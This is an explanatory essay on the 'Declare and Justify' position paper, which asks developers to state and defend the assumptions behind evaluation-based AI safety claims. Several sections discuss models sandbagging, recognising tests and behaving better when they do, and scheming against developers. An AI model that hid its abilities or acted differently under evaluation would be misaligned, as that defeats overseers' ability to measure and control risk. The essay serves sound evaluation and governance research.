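# "Declare and Justify": Requiring Stated Assumptions Behind AI Evaluation Safety Claims

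## What is the paper, and which safety claims does it examine?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and governments have begun to rely on those tests in regulation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a system's failure to do something dangerous in a test is evidence of safety only under further assumptions, many of which nobody can yet justify well. They conclude that regulators who rely on such tests should make developers state and defend those assumptions, and should halt development if the defence is inadequate or the tests reveal unacceptable danger.

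*Declare and Justify* is a short position paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's listing is dated 16 September 2024. The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 19 November and presented it as a poster on 15 December at the *Regulatable ML* workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main yearly machine learning conferences. The workshop brought together researchers and policy specialists to discuss the practical problems of regulating models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) took the argument further in a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, where they asked which jobs AI evaluations can do at all.

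Peter Barnett is a researcher at MIRI who, according to MIRI, works on the uses and limits of AI evaluations and their role in regulation. Barnett started in physics, then did technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Lisa Thiergart founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team in February 2024 and led its research. Thiergart has since left to direct a task force on AI security at the Institute for Security and Technology, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Thiergart* page.

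The team does technical research to support policy. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists four areas of work: international coordination, security standards for AI developers, the means to shut down dangerous development if countries agree this is needed, and regulation, which includes working out when current safety plans are likely to fail. *Declare and Justify* falls under regulation. The institute as a whole now has a much stronger aim, which its *Research* page describes as attempting to halt the development of increasingly general AI models. It worked on alignment for most of its history, but announced in 2024 that this research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

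That background matters because the paper ends with a rule for halting development. Its main argument is that if a government chooses to regulate through evaluations, it should ask what assumptions those evaluations depend on. This argument does not depend on MIRI's view of the danger. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could accept it and disagree only about how well the assumptions must be defended.

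### What a failed test is supposed to show

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people manage to do with the model, which might compare testers who have access to it with testers who do not. Barnett and Thiergart deal mostly with tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model passes by showing that it can do something harmful, so failing is the better result for safety.

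A model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. If a model breaks into a test server, it has shown that it can. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools, phrased the request badly or stopped too early. In the companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound, which a safety claim needs.

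Developers make such claims in two kinds of document. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and how it responds when the tests show danger. The paper mainly examines three early frameworks. Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. All three companies have since revised their policies. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

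The early frameworks differ in wording but work in much the same way. The developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability, tests whether a model has reached or is approaching one, and promises protective measures if it has. OpenAI, for example, graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. It committed to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to develop further only those that scored high or below. The developer continues as long as the tests find nothing, so the protection these frameworks offer depends heavily on what a negative result means.

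### Testing a model that exists

Suppose the worry is that a model could help attackers break in by finding flaws in widely used software. Barnett and Thiergart describe the evaluation of an existing model in four steps, which in this case would run roughly as follows.

1. Evaluators identify the threat vectors, the routes by which the system could cause serious harm. Here an attacker gives the model the code of a common server program, the model finds a flaw that nobody has reported, and the attacker uses it to enter a large number of machines.
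2. They design proxy tasks, safe test tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. They might write small programs with known flaws planted in them and ask the model to find and trigger those flaws.
3. They elicit the model's capabilities, which means working to get the best performance out of it. They improve the prompts, let the model run code and use a debugger, allow it many attempts, and perhaps train it further on solved examples.
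4. They assess the results against a threshold. If the model solves enough of the tasks, the developer has to add protections or hold the model back. If it solves few, the developer concludes that the model cannot cause serious harm by this route.

The conclusion in the fourth step assumes that a model which fails the proxy tasks lacks the dangerous capability, but the procedure itself does nothing to support that assumption. The evaluators observed only that they did not get this model to solve these particular tasks with the tools and time they had. To conclude that nobody will use the model to break into servers, one has to believe that the evaluators thought of the right attack routes, that the planted flaws resemble real ones in the respects that matter, and that no attacker will get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

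Each of those beliefs already involves a judgement at the earlier steps. In 2023 OpenAI left the mere discovery of flaws out of its lowest grade of cyber risk, reasoning that the harm lies in building and using an attack, not in identifying a weakness. That choice is defensible, but it determines what the tests look for. Choosing proxy tasks also requires judgement. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. Real targets, however, do not come from that set. CSET notes more generally that many safety metrics are proxies for a risk and therefore measure it imperfectly. Proxies are hard to avoid because measuring the risk directly would mean carrying out an attack.

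The companion paper describes a case in which the inference would have failed at the third step. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. A later effort called Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of these flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. This case covers only one model and one class of flaw, so it is little evidence of how often testers underestimate a model by this much. But an evaluator who had stopped at 5% would have reported that the model was weak, and could not have detected the mistake from the score.

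### Who has to be unable to do it

How much a safety claim relies on the inference depends on the kind of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do harm, and autonomy risk is the risk that a system causes harm by acting on its own against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's first policy named both as sources of catastrophe. The labels in the other early frameworks can mislead. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, "autonomy" meant the misuse of models that can act independently over long periods, and the company left protection against systems that work against humans for a later version.

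To assess misuse, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. They may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a copy of the model without safety training, or the freedom to train it specifically for the dangerous task. Attackers lose most of that disadvantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but are much less sure that they can outdo states. They therefore regard a sound misuse evaluation as possible in principle, but think the evaluations of 2024 very likely missed important threat vectors or failed to draw out what the models could do.

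For autonomy risk, the comparison is between the evaluators and the model itself. The model might use abilities that no human tester has managed to elicit. It might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose, if it recognised the test and had a reason to hide its abilities. In the software example, a sandbagging model's low score would look exactly like an incapable model's.

The risks also differ in when harm can occur. A developer who finds a misuse capability after training can still prevent that misuse by not releasing the model, provided nobody steals it. A powerful system that acts against its developers could do harm while they are training it or using it internally, before anyone tests the finished product. This is one reason developers want to know what the next model will be able to do.

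### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Nobody can test a model before training it, so developers test for what Barnett and Thiergart call precursor capabilities, abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one and so to give warning of it. This adds a step to the procedure. For the software example the five steps would be:

1. Evaluators identify the threat vectors that a more capable future model could open up, say, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems with no human help.
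2. They identify precursor capabilities for each. A model that will one day do this alone should presumably first be able to turn a flaw that is already public into a working attack.
3. They design proxy tasks for the precursor, such as a set of old, long-repaired flaws in an isolated test network.
4. They elicit the current model's best performance on those tasks.
5. They assess whether the precursor is present. If it is, the developer prepares protections or pauses. If it is not, the developer goes on scaling, which here means making models more capable through more computing power or better methods, until the next scheduled test.

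The inference in the fifth step is that warning signs will come early enough to act on. It includes everything in the first inference, since a failed proxy task must now show that the *precursor* is absent. It also requires the precursor to come first, with enough time afterward for someone to notice and respond.

Two of the early frameworks specified the size of that gap. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern, and it called this margin a safety buffer. If the danger begins at effective compute *D*, the warning appears at *D*/6. In the worst case, a test just before *D*/6 finds nothing, and the next one detects the precursor at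 about 4*D*/6, two thirds of the way to the danger. Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold interval and a buffer of at least sixfold, so with the smallest buffer, the second test could come just short of *D*. Both companies also planned to test every three months, because a model can improve after its main training.

The arithmetic is sound if the gap is as large as the developer assumes. If the true gap in Anthropic's scheme were threefold, a model could fail the warning test just before *D*/3 and be a third of the way past *D* by the next test. More frequent testing would help with that, but not if the precursor and the dangerous capability arrived together, which Barnett and Thiergart point out could happen if some third factor produced both. For instance, a general improvement in following long, intricate code might let a model learn, in a single training run, both to exploit the old flaws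 and to find new ones. Better scaffolding might add both abilities without new training.

The developers were fairly candid about the weak points in these inferences, so it is slightly unfair to call the inferences unstated. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models", and it did not expect its evaluations to be comprehensive. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and its list of risks as almost certainly incomplete. But a regulator can't use these general admissions to judge whether to believe a particular model's low score on a particular set of planted flaws. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify each claim, so they divide the two inferences into ten assumptions that a developer would have to defend.

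## Which assumptions does a safety claim rest on, and do they hold?

Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model is safe, and seven more behind the claim that warning signs will appear before a future model becomes dangerous. They don't present the list as complete. When their verdict on an assumption differs between misuse and autonomy risks, they give a separate verdict for each.

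| Model | Assumption | Verdict for misuse | Verdict for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1. Evaluators have considered every relevant threat vector | May be justifiable, though difficult against states | May be much harder, since a system may notice routes that humans miss |
| Existing | 2. The proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks | Potentially justifiable, with expert knowledge | Unclear how to justify |
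| Existing | 3. Evaluators elicit the model's capabilities adequately | May be justifiable if evaluators have better access than attackers | Currently unclear how to justify |
| Future | 4. Evaluators have considered the next model's threat vectors | May become justifiable, but is not at present | Not feasible to justify |
| Future | 5. The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors | Much as for 2 | Much as for 2 |
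| Future | 6. The precursors are necessary for the dangerous capabilities | Not rigorously justifiable at present | The same |
| Future | 7. Evaluators elicit the precursors adequately | Much as for 3 | Much as for 3 |
| Future | 8. The compute gap between precursor and danger is wide enough | Not robustly justifiable | The same |
| Future | 9. Evaluators track everything that raises capability | May be feasible, especially if developers must report honestly | The same |
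| Future | 10. Evaluators' forecasts are accurate | No track record yet | The same |

These verdicts are more mixed than the paper's conclusion might suggest. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could in principle justify all three assumptions for misuse of an existing model. They are pessimistic mostly about autonomy and forecasting.

### When failing a proxy task means something

A model's failure at a proxy task supports a safety claim only if any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task. For example, if every model that can break into a real server can also trigger a planted flaw, then a model that cannot trigger the flaw cannot break in. But if a model could get in some other way, such as by writing emails that persuade an employee to hand over a password, its failure to trigger the flaw does not show that it cannot break in.

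Models that do badly on planted flaws will probably tend to do badly on real ones, but a safety claim also has to cover models that do badly only on the planted ones. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to be a particular problem with autonomous systems, which may exploit threat vectors in inhuman ways that don't require being good at the proxy task.

An easier proxy task is more likely to be necessary for the dangerous capability. A model that can't write a ten-line program, for example, almost certainly can't write an attack. But harmless models pass easy tests too, and by 2026 the best models also passed many harder ones, so developers could no longer base a safety claim on failure at those tests. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because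 of its hacking ability. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, with scores near the maximum.

Proxies can also overstate what a model can do in practice. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, studied code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. In a danger test, this kind of error would cause false alarms, whereas the safety claim is threatened when a dangerous model fails the test.

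Three of the forecasting assumptions (4, 5 and 7) repeat these requirements for a model that nobody has trained yet. The other four are new and apply only after the evaluators have got the first three right.

### How much should a pass reassure anyone?

A calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how well the assumptions have to hold. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that a safe model always passes, and that evaluators miss a dangerous model if any of three independent assumptions fails.

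If each assumption holds with probability 0.9, all three hold with probability 0.9³, or about 0.729. The evaluators therefore miss a dangerous model with probability 0.271, and Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.271) / (0.2 × 0.271 + 0.8) ≈ 0.063.

A model that passes is still dangerous with probability 6.3%. That probability falls to 0.7% if each assumption holds with probability 0.99. It rises to about 18% if each holds with probability 0.5, in which case the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

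So a test with fairly good assumptions cuts the risk to about a third of its earlier level. That is useful, but 6.3% is still a lot if "dangerous" means capable of causing a catastrophe. This helps explain why Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions behind high-risk systems to hold "with very high probability". Forecasting needs more assumptions, and with seven at 0.9 each, the remaining risk is 11.5%.

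The calculation is crude, and some of its simplifications make the risk look too high. Evaluators who overlook one threat vector may still catch the model on another. The assumptions are also unlikely to be independent, since a team that misunderstands attackers will probably both miss threat vectors and choose poor proxies. If all three assumptions always held or failed together, and held with probability 0.9, the remaining risk would be 2.4%. A bigger problem is that nobody has a good way to estimate these probabilities.

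### Has the evaluator seen the model's best?

In their companion paper on elicitation, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do, so a model's failure on a test doesn't set an upper bound on its capability. They think more thorough testing would not remove this limit, which applies to any method that judges capability from observed behaviour.

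The main example in "Declare and Justify", GPT-4 Turbo's jump on software-flaw tests after better scaffolding, is dated. It concerns a 2024 model, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves thought that later models, if developers trained them to act as agents, might depend less on scaffolding and be easier to elicit. Two of their other arguments are less dated. The first is that models can pick up a skill from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning, so a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might manage the whole task once it has the right material. The second is that evaluators can use extra training to bring out hidden abilities where humans can supply examples, but humans can't supply examples of a kind of attack they haven't discovered.

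The claim about upper bounds is too strong for misuse, where evaluators only need to outdo the attackers. It seems right for autonomy, at least until someone finds a way to measure capability that doesn't rely on the model's performance.

Guidance on elicitation has improved since 2024. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), treats elicitation as an experiment. It says evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one portion of the test items and report results only on another portion they have not looked at. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, say whether the model's safeguards were on, and justify the link between the benchmark and the real-world ability. An evaluator who did all this would already have written down much of the case for assumptions 2 and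 3.

However, the guidance covers automated tests with existing benchmarks. It leaves out the special problems of testing agents, where scaffolding matters a great deal, and the interpretation of results, which is the step Barnett and Thiergart question. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, gives some reason to think that leaving out interpretation matters. It includes an experiment in which the performance evaluators report depends strongly on their modelling assumptions.

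### What if the model knows it is a test?

Barnett and Thiergart's worry about sandbagging was largely theoretical in 2024. There is now more evidence, though much of it concerns a related problem, evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested.

The clearest experiment comes from a project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, so ordinary test results would have made it look safer than it was.

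Reading a model's written reasoning can miss evaluation awareness. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of it in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time, but in the model's internal states 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to those internal states. Apollo is one of those evaluators and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures support it.

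These results are about how a model tends to behave. They don't show that a model hid something it could do, which would undermine a capability test. According to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler et al., 2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models are beginning to underperform during safety testing. In November 2026, METR published a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. This ability isn't sandbagging either, but it makes it harder to assume that a model treats every test alike.

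Some evidence points the other way. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, in which an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR determine that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers raised METR's confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models in it much less often considered that they might be in a test.

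Work of this kind is how one would justify the third assumption for autonomy risk, and it suggests that Barnett and Thiergart's verdict, "currently unclear", was a little too bleak for models of GPT-5's level. The same justification may not hold for stronger models. METR's conclusion depended on the developer answering honestly and on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it was doing, and the Mythos Preview figures suggest that written reasoning leaves some things out.

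### Do the warning signs come first, and early enough?

The sixth assumption applies the proxy argument to the order in which capabilities appear. If a model can acquire the dangerous capability without the precursor, a developer may create a dangerous model while still waiting for the precursor to appear. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are fairly safe to assume. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers have no good general method for showing that one capability must come before another, so in practice a developer argues from the order in which earlier models acquired them.

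The eighth assumption is that necessary precursors appear early enough before the dangerous capability to be useful. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how large this gap will be, or whether there will be one, and that a model might go from having few of the precursors to having all of them over a small increase in scale.

Mythos Preview is the best test so far of both assumptions, and the precursor approach did reasonably well on the first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, says that models already had sophisticated cyber capabilities throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 marked a notable jump in February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. People who followed the tests should not have been surprised that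 a dangerous hacking model was coming.

The evidence on timing is less comforting. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, most of them measuring the ability to exploit known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). Mythos Preview came out only about two months after Opus 4.6, while the early frameworks planned a test every three months. (Release dates are only a rough guide, since developers can test models before release.) An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved partway through its development, was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, so an evaluator who tested only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

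Anthropic noticed the danger in time to restrict access, but it did so by testing a model it had already made. Testing at that stage would have been too late for a system that acted against its developers during training.

Epoch AI's evidence suggests that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the leap came in exploiting them. One might expect the reverse, with a model learning to exploit public flaws before it learns to find new ones. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had the new model check their code, it found one low-severity flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Reported serious flaws at 21 organisations did rise to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the rise may reflect spending. If so, the ability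 to exploit public flaws would have appeared too late to warn that models were about to become good at finding flaws. It is still a necessary precursor to a full attack, which requires both abilities.

### Can evaluators track the inputs and predict the result?

A compute gap is useful only if evaluators know how much of it a new model has crossed. The ninth assumption is therefore that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including changes in architecture, data, training methods and algorithms. Barnett and Thiergart were right that measuring compute alone is not enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including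 some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so these findings don't mean regulators can ignore it.

Data matters as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of yearly public data sets and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while better designs improved it 3.7-fold. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the ratio may be quite different at the frontier, but it would be surprising if data stopped mattering there.

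Instead of tracking compute, data and algorithms separately, an evaluator can track their joint effect through pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. The loss falls when any of the three improves, and Kaplan says it can forecast a model's strength after that stage. But it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for successful behaviour. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning.

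The loss itself has also become harder to extrapolate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. On a logarithmic scale, the loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. At the new rate, it falls more between two quarterly tests than it used to fall in a year. Tests at fixed steps of effective compute would adapt to this automatically if the developer measured effective compute correctly, but tests at fixed time intervals would not.

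It isn't clear that the acceleration reflects a lasting change. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Whether Mythos Preview breaks the trend is also disputed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it does not, given its size and the time elapsed, but that developers' renewed ability to increase size is effectively a break. If these explanations are right, they support the ninth assumption in a way, because someone who knew what the companies were doing could have predicted the jumps.

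Developers have begun to disclose more of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. But outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Tracking inputs therefore looks feasible for a regulator with access, roughly as Barnett and Thiergart expected, but much less feasible for the public.

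The last assumption is that evaluators can use all this to make accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart objected in 2024 that no track record existed, and that there might be too few generations of models to build one before the dangerous ones arrived. Some record now exists, and forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A forecaster who extended the older trend would therefore have underestimated progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found the opposite error by comparing projections from benchmark scores with the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The projected tasks were 33 times too long for OpenAI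 and 41 times too long for Google, partly because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work.

A developer who forecasts too little progress may train a dangerous model before the next test. Forecasting too much only leads the developer to pause or add protections too early. A wider buffer would guard against forecasts that are too low, but the developer would stop more often for dangers that are still some way off.

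## What would regulators require, and what are the objections?

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers who rely on evaluations should list the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify each one. Developers would publish both the list and the justifications unless doing so would be dangerous, for example by alerting attackers to a new threat vector. Third-party experts would then review them. Where the law already requires developers to publish safety protocols, they would include the list in those protocols.

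In the example of the planted software flaws, the developer could no longer offer a low score alone as evidence of safety. It would also have to defend its choice of flaws, perhaps by comparing them with ones attackers have used, and explain why no attacker would get more out of the model than the developer's testers did. A reviewer might reply that the tests didn't cover attacks that trick employees into revealing passwords.

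Developers could also admit that they can't justify an assumption. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run the evaluations anyway, since the results are useful information about the model. But the developers shouldn't use those results to argue that the model is safe, or draw conclusions about its capabilities beyond the specific tests.

### When would development have to stop?

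Under the proposal, regulators could halt development, and certain deployments, in either of these situations:

- Evaluations show a sufficiently high probability that a system is dangerous, or that future systems will be dangerous before adequate security precautions exist. Regulators could set red lines in advance, capability thresholds beyond which development must stop, and yellow lines, beyond which it may continue only with extreme caution.
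- The developer supplies no list of assumptions and justifications, or the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions must hold "with very high probability".

Requiring developers to justify their assumptions is much stricter than requiring them to stop at signs of danger, because a developer can fail the justification requirement even when the tests find nothing. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions about autonomous systems and future models. A developer who wants to train a more capable model has to rely on some of those assumptions or find a safety argument that doesn't depend on evaluations. So if a regulator applied the rule strictly to high-risk systems, much of frontier development would stop. Companies might still be able to deploy some existing models, since the assumptions about misuse are easier to defend.

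The paper nonetheless presents the proposal as "a practical measure to enhance transparency". That fairly describes the disclosure duty but understates the halting rule. The paper also varies in how firmly it recommends a halt. The abstract and conclusion say that development should be halted in these situations, while the section on regulation says that regulation "could mandate" the rule. If a government adopted only the disclosure duty, developers would have to publish the weak points in their arguments but could continue development.

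The choice of rule matters when test results are inconclusive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company's models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run. Anthropic can therefore no longer make a strong argument that a given model poses little risk, but it doesn't think these tests strongly support a claim of high risk either. A regulator who needed evidence of danger to intervene would probably let Anthropic continue. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, Anthropic would have to find better evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, argue that its safeguards are sufficient, or stop. Anthropic says that in such cases it has added the safeguards as a precaution.

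### What does the paper leave open?

Barnett and Thiergart don't say who would appoint or pay the reviewers, or whether a regulator would have to accept their verdict. Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, makes suggestions for a different kind of document, and they would work here too. The public would know who the reviewers were, and the reviewers would have no financial ties to AI companies, perhaps with a contract ruling out payments from them for the next five years. The developer would follow a published policy on redactions, and the reviewers would say publicly whether the redactions had removed key evidence of risk. Without checks like these, developers could use the exception for dangerous information to hide weak arguments.

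The paper gives no figure for "very high probability" and doesn't specify whether the standard applies to each assumption or to all of them together. If the ten assumptions are independent and each holds with probability 0.99, all ten hold with a probability of only about 0.90. For all ten to hold with probability 0.99, each would need a probability of about 0.999. A reviewer would probably be unable to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 for a claim such as "we have considered every relevant threat vector".

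The paper also does not define a high-risk system. A definition based on capability would be somewhat circular, since the regulator would need evaluations to decide whether the strict standard for evaluations applied. A definition based on training compute would avoid that problem but miss models that become dangerous through better algorithms.

Enforcement is the largest gap. A halted developer might want to keep using its model internally, or to continue training that it describes as safety research. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which MIRI published in 2025 as the views of Collman, Rogero and Brewer, identifies a loophole of this kind in OpenAI's first framework. OpenAI promised to restrict work on models with critical risk but exempted "safety-enhancing development", and Collman and colleagues could not tell which training methods that ruled out. A law based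 on *Declare and Justify* would need a much clearer definition of development, and someone with enough access to check that it had stopped.

### Would the declarations mean anything?

Developers might learn to write declarations that satisfy reviewers without thinking any harder about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that current safety cases for AI could develop this problem, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They propose building the safety argument throughout a system's life, from early design to decommissioning. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of the choices engineers made while developing them, and that testing is only one part of the safety argument. A developer who listed assumptions only after training would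 have few such choices left to make.

The best reply is that competent reviewers would reject boilerplate. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a similar document for AI systems that inform decisions about people, such as job applicants. They agree that a completed template provides no assurance by itself and say reviewers need expertise, independence, resources and access to the evidence.

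But even good reviewers would struggle if developers concealed their doubts, and the halting rule gives developers a reason to conceal them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for Anthropic's 2026 policy change was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

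Mukundan and colleagues offer a more graduated rule. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution can gather more, narrow the system's use or refrain from relying on it. It must suspend use if the evidence contradicts its claim or an important assumption fails. Under such a rule, developers would lose less by being honest. The rule works better for deployment than for training, though. A developer can restrict who uses a finished model, but those restrictions may not help if the model is dangerous inside the company.

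Even an honest list of assumptions would omit any that nobody had noticed. Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where it isn't enough to avoid the mines one can detect. They want developers to estimate both the total risk, including risk from threats they have not identified, and the risk that remains after safeguards. They cite super-persuasion as an example of a gap. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive models because it didn't understand that capability well enough.

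Barnett and Thiergart have a partial answer, since their first assumption is that evaluators have considered every relevant threat vector. A developer would have to defend that claim, and a reviewer could cite persuasion as a reason to doubt it. This doesn't help with threats the reviewer has also missed. Collman and colleagues accept that an estimate of unknown risk would be largely a guess, but a developer who had to publish the guess would find it harder to treat the missing risks as zero.

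### Is the standard too strict?

Feakins and colleagues' account of British safety regulation suggests an objection they don't make themselves, that the standard is too strict. Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", the person responsible for a system may accept the remaining risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Nuclear plants, for instance, always carry some risk of a radiological spill. A developer could reasonably ask why AI companies should have to meet a stricter test.

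Collman and colleagues would reply that AI companies don't yet meet the ordinary standard. To run a nuclear plant legally, operators need a deep understanding of how it works and enough redundancy that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues compare the stakes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later proposal that Barnett co-wrote. They say many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, whereas governments strictly control risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

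That comparison is much less persuasive to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. Even so, the British principle requires the person responsible to have some idea of how large the remaining risk is. If the assumptions behind the evaluations are unjustified, a developer doesn't know how large it is. The principle could help a regulator decide how much risk to accept, but it can't replace the justifications.

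A more practical worry is that companies won't be able to make strong enough safety arguments in time. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of expert views, reports Greenblatt's argument that within four years, companies are unlikely to achieve the necessary cybersecurity or deal adequately with scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Joshua Clymer, a safety case researcher, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could already offer high assurance against some current misuse risks, but expects no such assurance against extinction-level threats from dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years.

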